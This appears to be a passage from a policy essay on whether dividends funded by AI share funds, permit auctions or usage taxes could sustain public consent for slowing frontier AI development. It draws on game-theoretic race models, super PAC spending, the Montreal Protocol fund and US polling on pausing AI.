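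The second answer is that ownership brings control. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing wealth in an economy where AI does most of the work. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only through laws and taxes. With a wealth fund, the state can also act as a shareholder, and it keeps that power even if a company moves abroad. Senator Sanders's bill would go further than ordinary share ownership, because the public's board members could put safety ahead of profit and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

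That is a serious protection, but it covers only the board members, not the politicians above them. Congress would spend the fund's money, write the safety laws and draw up the lists of possible commissioners. A majority that had promised voters health care paid for by AI shares would have little reason to list commissioners who wanted to shrink the fund. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends." If owning shares did make people watch AI companies' behavior more closely, that could help or hurt a slowdown, depending on whether they followed the accident reports or the share price.

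The American government took a majority stake in the Continental Illinois bank in 1984 and stakes in General Motors and many banks after the 2008 financial crisis. But Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that it generally planned to keep them only until the crisis passed. The Treasury could tolerate a conflict of interest for a few years, but it could not tolerate one in a permanent fund, which would still exist in the seventh year of a slowdown.

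Some critics fear the opposite effect. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that Senator Sanders's plans would slow innovation. Both sides could be right at different times. If the government took half of every large AI company, it would frighten investors and cut funding for new models in the first years. Afterwards, it would own half of what remained and would want it to grow.

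Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate the two goals, raising money through taxes and influencing AI through publicly run models that compete with private ones. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) similarly distinguishes forms of ownership that share out gains from those that strengthen oversight. A government that wanted to slow AI down could, for example, hold shares with votes but no right to profits and fund a dividend from another source, though the choice of source would matter a great deal.

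### What a share fund does to the consent condition

The payment from a fund that owns AI shares is

d = s · r · V / N

where s is the fraction of the companies that the public owns, r is the fraction of the fund it pays out each year, V is the companies' total value and N is the population. Senator Sanders's bill would set s at 50% and r at 5%, so the public would receive 2.5% of V each year. The law fixes s and r, and N hardly changes, so the payment rises and falls in proportion to V.

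V depends on the profits that investors expect, and many of those profits would come from models that a slowdown would delay. V could therefore fall as soon as investors believed a slowdown was coming, even while the companies' current sales were still growing. The bill reduces the immediate effect a little by using the average of the fund's month-end values. If share prices fell by 40% halfway through the year, that year's payment would be 20% smaller and the next year's would be 40% smaller.

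Such a dividend can make consent harder to keep than no dividend at all. The consent condition, D + S ≥ G, treats the dividend as something voters get because of the slowdown. If they would also get a check without the slowdown, only the difference between the two checks should count:

(D₁ − D₀) + S ≥ G

Here D₁ is the payment with the slowdown and D₀ is the payment without it. With no dividend, the voter from the earlier example is $500 short of supporting the slowdown in its first year. Suppose a fund would pay $1,000 a year at full speed but $600 during a slowdown. The slowdown would then take another $400 from the voter, leaving them $900 short even though the government sends them $600 a year.

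Voters might not do this calculation, since people compare this year's check with last year's more easily than with one they never received. But a falling payment would be obvious, and opponents of the slowdown would remind voters of the cause. The Economist noted that direct ownership makes AI's gains more visible than a tax does. A fund would make the losses more visible too. Individually owned accounts, like those Amodei suggests, would probably have a stronger effect, because people could watch their own balances fall.

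All of this assumes that a slowdown would reduce V, but it might not, or not for long. Companies that stopped racing would spend less on training, and a limit that applied to all of them would protect the leaders from being overtaken. The leaders could then pay larger dividends from what their existing models earned. Wenger's argument that revenue needs time to catch up with spending also supports this view. If investors came to agree, the public's shares could hold their value and recipients would have little reason to oppose a slowdown. But investors who had paid for rapid growth would probably sell first, and the fund would have to get through at least one bad year before anyone knew whether larger dividends would support the share price.

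A dividend also has to be large enough to matter to voters before it can change their votes. A 3% stake that paid each person the price of a meal would give them no noticeable financial reason to favor faster AI development. It could still influence officials, who deal with the whole fund rather than one person's share. A small fund is therefore less of a threat to public consent for a slowdown than to strict regulation.

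### Permit auctions

A permit auction works differently because the government raises money from the restriction itself. The payment is

d = P(Q) · Q / N

where Q is the number of permits the government sells each year and P(Q) is the price that buyers will pay when that many are available. Because permits are worthless without a limit, D₀ is zero and the whole payment counts in favor of the slowdown.

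Whether recipients would want a tighter limit depends on how strongly buyers react to the price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, the permit price is proportional to Q^(1/ε) and revenue is proportional to Q^(1+1/ε), where Q is the quantity permitted.

Suppose the government sells 100 permits at $1 million each, raising $100 million, and then cuts the number to 90. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is −0.5, the price rises to about $1.23 million and revenue rises by 11%, to $111 million. If ε is −2, the price rises to only about $1.05 million and revenue falls by 5%, to $95 million. If ε is −1, revenue stays the same. Tightening the limit therefore raises the dividend only if demand is inelastic, meaning that ε is between 0 and −1.

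Nobody knows how elastic demand for frontier AI is, because no government has sold permits for it. A laboratory that thinks it is close to superintelligence might pay almost anything for the right to continue, which would make demand inelastic. A business that wants computing power for customer service would have other options, such as hiring people, so its demand would probably be more elastic.

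The elasticity would also change as the government tightened the limit. A buyer has to pay for both the permit and the data center. When permits are cheap, doubling their price barely changes the total cost, so few buyers drop out and revenue rises. When permits are expensive, doubling their price drives away many more buyers, and revenue can fall. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion to build, and the number companies want falls by 2% for every 1% rise in the total cost, including the permit. Revenue then peaks when a permit also costs $1 billion. At that price, companies build a quarter of the data centers they would have built without a limit.

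In this example, dividend recipients gain from tighter limits until the industry shrinks to a quarter of its unrestricted size, and lose from any further tightening. A permit dividend therefore gives voters a reason to keep some limit in place, but not always one as strict as safety requires. If safety required a 90% cut, the public would earn more by allowing a smaller one.

The permits would help only if they cover the activity the government is trying to restrain. If a slowdown restricts only frontier development but the permits cover all data centers, ending the slowdown would bring better models, which would make data centers more profitable and permits more valuable. Recipients would then want to end the slowdown and keep the limit on data centers.

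Plan A has a version of this problem. Its permits cover chips and robots, while a separate rule limits AI capability. Smarter AI makes robots more useful, so raising the capability limit would probably raise the permit price and the dividend. The treaty would discourage people from abandoning the whole deal, but they would still have a financial reason to want the capability limit raised early.

Selling permits for frontier training runs could fund a dividend, but only if the government allows some runs. Under a complete ban, there would be no permits to sell and no dividend. Permit money is therefore easiest to raise under a mild slowdown, when people probably need the least compensation, and impossible to raise from training under a near-total halt. To collect income every year, the government would also have to rent out permits or sell new ones annually instead of selling them outright.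 Outright sales would have one political benefit, though, because companies that had paid for permits would lobby to keep them scarce.

### Usage taxes and broad index funds

A usage tax takes a share of what people and businesses spend on AI. The payment is t · U / N, where t is the tax rate and U is yearly spending on AI services. Amodei has suggested a tax of 3% of the revenue from using models. A House bill from Representatives Casar, Sara Jacobs of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina would tax either the value of tokens at 2% or AI revenue at 3%, whichever raised more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). If unemployment went above 5%, the rates would rise with it. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care rather than fund checks.

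Because U measures sales of existing systems, it would not collapse when frontier development stopped, and it could keep growing for years as more businesses adopted the models. Better models would make it grow faster, so recipients would still gain something from speed, but their checks would not have to shrink during a slowdown. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use would suit a slowdown less well, because training also uses energy and revenue would fall when training stopped.

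The House bill's rising rates have the same problem as Bores's triggers. If a slowdown kept unemployment low, the tax would stay at its lowest rate and raise the least money.

A broad index fund owns a slice of the whole stock market, not only AI companies. The Economist preferred this design, partly because it avoids betting on which companies will end up with AI's profits. A broad fund would also give the public less financial interest in speed than an AI-only fund would. The writer in Prospect puts the seven largest American technology companies, all heavily invested in AI, at about a third of the value of the S&P 500. If a slowdown cut their value by 40% and did not affect the other companies, the index would fall by about 13%. The fund's owners would also lose money if an AI accident damaged the rest of the economy, so they would have some financial reason to care about safety.

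The table compares the four sources using invented numbers. Each of the first three pays $1,000 a year without a slowdown. The slowdown makes the value of AI companies 40% lower and AI spending 10% lower than they would otherwise have been. The last column applies the result to the voter who was $500 short.

| Source of the dividend | Payment without a slowdown | Payment with a slowdown | Difference | Voter's position |
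|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund of AI shares | $1,000 | $600 | −$400 | $900 short |
| Broad index fund | $1,000 | $867 | −$133 | $633 short |
| Usage tax | $1,000 | $900 | −$100 | $600 short |
| Permits for the restrained activity | $0 | $1,000 | +$1,000 | $500 to spare |

Congress could improve the usage tax by sending out the $900 only while the slowdown lasted. The whole payment would then count in the slowdown's favor, and the same voter would come out $400 ahead. But a candidate could still promise to end the slowdown and keep both the tax and the checks, which the next Congress would be free to do, whereas no candidate could make that promise about permits.

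## The case that the public is not the obstacle

Voters may already support a slowdown, though the arguments for and against a dividend both assume that they have to be won over. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

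If the public is willing, a slowdown depends on the AI companies, their investors and rival governments, any of which could block or end it by refusing. A dividend would pay people who had already agreed and leave these groups with the same reasons to refuse. The earlier voter who valued safety at $4,000 a year needed no payment for two years. If most voters are like that one, a government could spend the money better elsewhere.

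### Companies that cannot slow each other

In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes these statements as sincere and examines why they changed so little. Each company can slow only its own work, so one that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Amodei sees the same problem among countries, because democracies feel they must keep a lead over China.

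Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those deals commit money years ahead, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. They conclude that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

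That conclusion is probably too strong. Computing power can serve customers as well as train models, so a slowdown that allowed deployment would leave a use for much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered. Investors would still lose whatever they had paid in the expectation of better models, and they would fight to avoid that loss.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines whether companies could restrain themselves without a government. In its model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the leading company is level with or behind safety research. Once the company moves ahead, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

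A company earns e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much its own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. The result depends on λ, roughly the rate at which disasters happen when companies race past the safety line.

| Risk of disaster | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
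| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not racing |

The factor 1 − g is how much faster a racing company moves than one that keeps pace with safety research. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.9 falls in the middle range, where either outcome is possible. If safety research sped up, raising g to 0.8, and the risk past the line stayed at 0.9, the thresholds would drop to 0.2 and 0.4, and only restraint would be stable.

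In the middle range, companies race because they expect each other to race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. That small loss is enough to stop a profit-seeking company from slowing down first.

A dividend would do little about this. A flat tax on AI profits takes the same share from a company whether it races or holds back, so in this model it doesn't change the company's choice. A tax whose rate rose with profits would reduce the reward for pulling ahead and could help, regardless of how the government used the revenue.

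Secrecy makes restraint harder because companies see only each other's released models. If g is 0.5 and a model stays hidden for six months, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In much of the middle range, companies will keep holding back only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories and report on unreleased models.

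Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another way around the problem of going first. Companies could sign a contract whose limits, like those of many treaties, take effect only after a set number have joined. A government could go further and bind every company in its territory at once, so that companies could stop a slowdown only by blocking the law.

### Spending against candidates

Some of the industry's leaders have tried to do that through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Stan reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among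 the largest donors.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry. A group collects an enormous sum, uses it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. The group spent more than $8 million against him. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026).

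Bores lost in June. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive race, but the result is weak evidence that money from AI companies can defeat a popular policy. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent even more to help Bores. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, and Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* puts the total for all committees supporting him at $19 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favorite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

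The industry did worse after that. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge attributes to the committees discovering how unpopular AI had become. The most they spent on a competitive general-election candidate was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia won a Utah state Senate seat after openly criticizing the committees and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

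These results support the claim that the public is not the obstacle, but they also suggest that the companies have a weaker veto than the argument requires. Election results don't show all of the companies' influence, though. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to send other politicians a signal. There is no way to count any bills that lawmakers decided not to write after watching the campaign against Bores.

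Congress does nothing by default, which also helps Leading the Future. Supporters of a slowdown need majorities in both chambers and a president's signature, while opponents need only enough senators to stall the bill. If those senators listen to companies more than to voters, a side payment might do more good if it went to the companies, much as some governments have paid coal firms to close plants early.

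### The race between two countries

Payments to American voters are less likely to influence a rival government than any other party that could block a slowdown, because an American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories. Carlsmith's model of two countries helps show what could influence a rival government. In the model, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If humanity survives, the winner leads the world or, if neither country rushed, the resulting order falls somewhere between a world led by your country and one led by the rival.

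Carlsmith doesn't say how much a government would value each of these worlds. Suppose it values a world it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.7, a world its rival leads at 0.4, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first. The government's expected values are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.63 | 0.16 |
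| **You race** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race.

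#### When a side payment would help

The government in the table doesn't need a bribe. It already prefers joint restraint (0.63) to racing ahead of a rival that holds back (0.50). What it lacks is confidence in the rival. If p is the chance that the rival really holds back, restraint is the better choice when

0.63p + 0.16(1 − p) ≥ 0.50p + 0.33(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 57%. Inspections can raise p directly, so verification matters more than money for this government.

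Money matters for a government that would race even if it fully trusted its rival. Suppose a government thinks a world led by its rival is no better than extinction, and values that world at 0, a shared order at 0.5 and leading the world at 1. Joint restraint is then worth 0.45, because it carries a 90% chance of survival, while racing alone is still worth 0.50. A side payment worth 0.05, a twentieth of the value of leading the world, would close the gap.

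Even then, the payment works only with verification. A government that could cheat without getting caught would take the money and race. If inspectors would catch it with probability q, and a cheater who was caught would lose the whole payment, t, then restraint requires

q × t ≥ 0.05

The payment needed to secure restraint gets smaller as inspection improves. It has to be worth 0.05 if inspectors would catch all cheating, 0.10 if they would catch half, and 0.50 if they would catch a tenth.

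A government that doesn't believe in the danger would need a much larger payment to agree to restraint. If it thought the chance of extinction was 5% whatever anyone did, and otherwise valued the outcomes as in the table, racing alone would be worth 0.95 and joint restraint about 0.67. The payment would need to be worth about 0.28, more than five times as much as before. Carlsmith warns that such a government might race regardless and might not want an agreement that slowed everyone down. Showing it convincing evidence of the danger would probably cost far less than paying it.

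Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar conclusions with a more detailed model. Two countries either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how certain everyone is that superintelligence is possible. The model produces four situations, each suggesting a different remedy.

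| Situation | Stable outcome | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | None needed |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Verification |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A side payment to the laggard |
| Preemption | Both race | A smaller prize for winning, or more fear of catastrophe |

A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause stable even when countries are less afraid of catastrophe. The leading country could shrink the prize by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence with the loser, but nobody could force the winner to keep that promise. Yearly payments during the slowdown would be more believable, and either side could stop cooperating if the other cheated.

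Barnett thinks governments may obstruct verification by refusing to let a rival inspect military data centers or secret research programs. But he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. They had agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites as early as 1987.

### The fund that paid countries to give up CFCs

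The main precedent for offering countries money to accept a restraint also dates from that period. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. China and India, which expected to sell their growing populations many more refrigerators, stayed out at first.

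In 1990, the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrialized countries pay into it, roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and developing countries receive the money. A committee with equal numbers from each group decides how to spend it. The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs," the extra expense of complying with the treaty. For example, it pays for converting a refrigerator factory, licensing a substitute chemical or retiring equipment early. It does not try to compensate countries for all the growth they might have had with cheap CFCs.

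The first three-year budget was $160 million, plus up to $80 million if more developing countries joined, mainly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999, the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production in stages. Total contributions have since passed $4 billion. Developing countries had ended nearly all CFC production and use by 2010, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

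Countries had reasons to join besides the money. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that they could sell. The Fund therefore shows that a fairly small payment can bring reluctant countries into an agreement when staying out is already unattractive and compliance is cheap.

AI differs most in what countries would give up by complying. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but no substitute would give a country what it would gain by building superintelligence first. AI also involves far more money. The Fund's contributions over three decades total about a hundredth of the value of the computing deals that Anthropic signed in eleven months.

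A similar fund could still help cover the smaller costs of a slowdown, such as buying monitoring equipment, moving chips into inspected data centers, or giving poorer countries access to existing AI. It would probably win over countries with little chance of leading the AI race much more easily than it would China.

The Fund also shows why payment needs verification. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had paid to end production. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Scientists caught this cheating by sampling the air at distant stations, a method that would not detect a secret training run.

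### When payment weakens consent

Another objection is that, even if voters matter, paying them could weaken their support for a slowdown. Once the government offers them money, people who supported it because they thought it was right may start to consider whether the deal is worth it instead. Economists call this motivation crowding out.

The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland, which was choosing a site for nuclear waste in the early 1990s. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) recounts how the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee went door to door in possible host communities and asked residents whether they would accept the site. About half said yes, even though most thought it could be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes.

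The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept the site if parliament paid every resident. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 a year. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee reported that acceptance fell from 51% to 25%. Larger offers did no better than smaller ones. When the researchers raised the offer to people who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

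The same thing could happen to a slowdown. Suppose a voter values the risk avoided at $2,600 a year, against a forgone gain of $2,500, and so supports the slowdown without any payment. Suppose $1,500 of that $2,600 reflects a feeling that caution is a duty to other people. If a $1,000 dividend destroyed that feeling, the voter would have the dividend plus $1,100 of remaining concern, for a total of $2,100. That is $400 less than the forgone gain, so the voter would now oppose the slowdown.

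The survey has weaknesses. The questions were hypothetical, and respondents answered first without an offer of money and then with one. Some may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought, although Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this and found little evidence of it. Others may have refused in the hope of a better offer, but raising the offer persuaded almost nobody.

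Later events were less discouraging for compensation. In 1994, the citizens of Wolfenschiessen, the community chosen for the site, approved it with compensation on offer. Voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden then blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002. In 2005, four South Korean localities voted on hosting a site for lower-level radioactive waste, with a package worth 300 billion won (about $300 million) for the winner. Gyeongju won with about 90% in favor. Residents may have seen the money as a prize rather than a bribe because localities were competing for it.

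Other research suggests that whether payment backfires depends on the people and the form of payment. Mellström and Johannesson found in a 2008 Swedish experiment that offering money nearly halved the share of women who agreed to become blood donors, but had no significant effect on men. Letting people give the money to charity removed the effect. Eßer (2026), in *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, notes that a price can strengthen people's motivation as well as weaken it. The Swiss survey is therefore good evidence that payment can backfire, but not that it usually does.

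An AI dividend also differs from payment for accepting a waste site, because everyone would receive it and nobody would have to live near a hazard. Voters might see it as their share of a common resource. But the dividend would build support for a slowdown only if voters knew that ending the slowdown would end the checks, and the more clearly the government made that connection, the more the checks would look like payment for a vote.

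### Why agreement has to last

Supporters of a dividend can reply that public support may not protect a slowdown, because many people who want one will vote on other issues. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other, but Rogelberg reports that it still ranked only 29th. An AI company has far more at stake than these voters and can wait for a friendlier Congress.

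A slowdown that began in 2029 and lasted eight years would face four congressional elections, two of them with a presidential race. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a government that ended the slowdown, the slowdown would have a 66% chance of surviving all four. With a 20% chance at each election, its odds of surviving would fall to 41%. Passive majority support in 2029 would not be enough if a small, determined opposition needed to win only one of those elections.

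Supporters of a slowdown also have reasons not to take the public for granted. Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. Barnett considers AI companies' political influence and governments' refusal to allow inspections reversible, but not society's growing dependence on AI. On that view, voters may be the easiest party to win over now, but their dependence on AI could make them the hardest to win back later.

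Voters also affect what a rival government will do. The government in Carlsmith's race needed to be at least 57% sure that the other side would hold back. If Chinese leaders thought an American slowdown had only a 41% chance of surviving the next four elections, they could reasonably decide to race from the start, even with perfect inspections. A dividend that voters would defend could raise that estimate, and might do more to persuade Chinese leaders than sending the same money directly to China.

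## What polls show about public support for slowing AI

Polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show public support for slowing AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people in late September from a randomly recruited panel. Many cheaper polls rely on people who sign up to take surveys online, which makes their samples less dependable.

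Other pollsters got figures from 44% to 71%. An Economist/YouGov poll got 71% in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, got 57% in March. A Politico survey cited in Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* got 44%.

The figures differ partly because pollsters give respondents different answer choices. Blue Rose let people say they weren't sure, and 15% did. Among the rest, 67% thought AI was moving too fast, close to AP-NORC's figure. Excluding unsure respondents also makes the rise in concern since 2023 look smaller. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 49% that year, but 19% were uncertain, so the share among people with a view was about 60%.

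Attitudes can also improve and then worsen again. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who believed AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A slowdown lasting eight years could include several such swings.

People who think AI is moving too fast may not have frontier development in mind. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. They quote a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

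A capability slowdown addresses the fear of losing control of AI, but it allows deployment to continue, so existing AI could go on replacing workers. Someone who supported the slowdown to protect a driving job might see little change in the first few years and decide the policy had failed.

### Support for a pause or a ban

Pollsters have also asked about specific limits. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the survey firm Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary halt to building AI that outperforms people at most tasks, lasting until tougher rules took effect. On a five-point scale, 36% strongly favored the idea and 5% strongly opposed it.

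The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that led a 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause, asked in its poll about an immediate pause. Data for Progress, a polling firm that works mostly for progressive causes, asked about Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The AI Policy Institute, which promotes AI regulation, had voters choose between pairs of policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

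| Poll | Who paid or ran it | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Survey firm, for itself | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | Advocate for a pause | US adults, 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% for |
| Data for Progress | Progressive polling firm | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
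| Bryson Gillette | Public affairs firm | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Letting companies build superintelligent AI | 58% against |
| AI Policy Institute | Advocate for regulation | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Advocate for regulation | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

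Polls by advocacy groups did not find more support than the others. Verasight, which had no obvious stake in a pause, found slightly more support for one than the Future of Life Institute did. Support depended far more on the alternative offered than on who ran the poll. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was safety standards rather than no regulation. The institute concludes that voters were mainly rejecting an unregulated industry. Its own preference may have contributed to the drop, because the option it favors included guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control.

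This matters because opponents of a slowdown could promise both safety standards and fast progress, and would probably not campaign for having no rules. The industry's largest super PAC network already asks for light national rules. Polls that found two-thirds support for a pause are weak evidence of how a pause would fare against such a promise. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found a similar preference for moderation, with Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

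### Questions that name a cost or a rival

Some polls ask people to weigh AI safety rules against faster development. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

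The downside in that question was slower AI, which many respondents would have counted as a benefit. The survey also didn't specify the rules, and "maintain" suggests keeping protections that already exist. Support was lower when a question proposed something new. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reported that 57% of voters wanted more oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

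In the Gallup survey, 80% of respondents accepted slower development for the sake of the rules, but 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must have given both answers. They may think American companies can follow the rules and still stay ahead, but a slowdown that let China catch up would force them to choose between the rules and an American lead.

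In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to AI development that managed the risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Soon afterward, a Fox News poll asked only about speed, without mentioning a rival. Six in 10 thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and about a third thought the pace was right (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

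Voters sounded more cautious when the question mentioned China, probably because that question had no middle option. If opinion was the same in both polls, around 60% of voters who were happy with the current pace picked "careful" when they had to choose. "Careful" is an easy word to agree with, and many of these voters might oppose an actual limit.

Competition with China does not yet seem to be a priority for most people. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents considered it highly important in the government's approach to AI, compared with 8 in 10 for human control. But they answered while the United States was ahead, so their answers are weak evidence of how voters would react in the third year of a slowdown, after a Chinese company had released a better model than any American one.

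None of these questions mentioned a personal loss, such as a smaller retirement account or a medical treatment delayed by years. The polls suggest that many people put a high value on S, the risk avoided, in the consent condition D + S ≥ G, but they barely measure G, the gain people think they would forgo. Hopes for medicine could raise G. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy.

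### Party splits

Republicans also want AI to slow down, though by smaller margins. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Data for Progress found a narrower gap on the Sanders and Casar bill, with 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans in favor. On the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions, such as whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, the parties were two to six points apart.

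Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. That could let a president of either party start a slowdown, but public consent might soon split along party lines. Annenberg asked 1,330 citizens whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but even there 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better.

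Naming a politician had a modest effect in a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that support for transferring half of the largest AI companies' stock to the public fell from 69% to 64% when the question linked the idea to Senator Sanders. This average drop could hide a larger one among Republicans. Opponents of a slowdown would also run a whole campaign against the president who signed it, a harsher test of public support than a name in a survey question.

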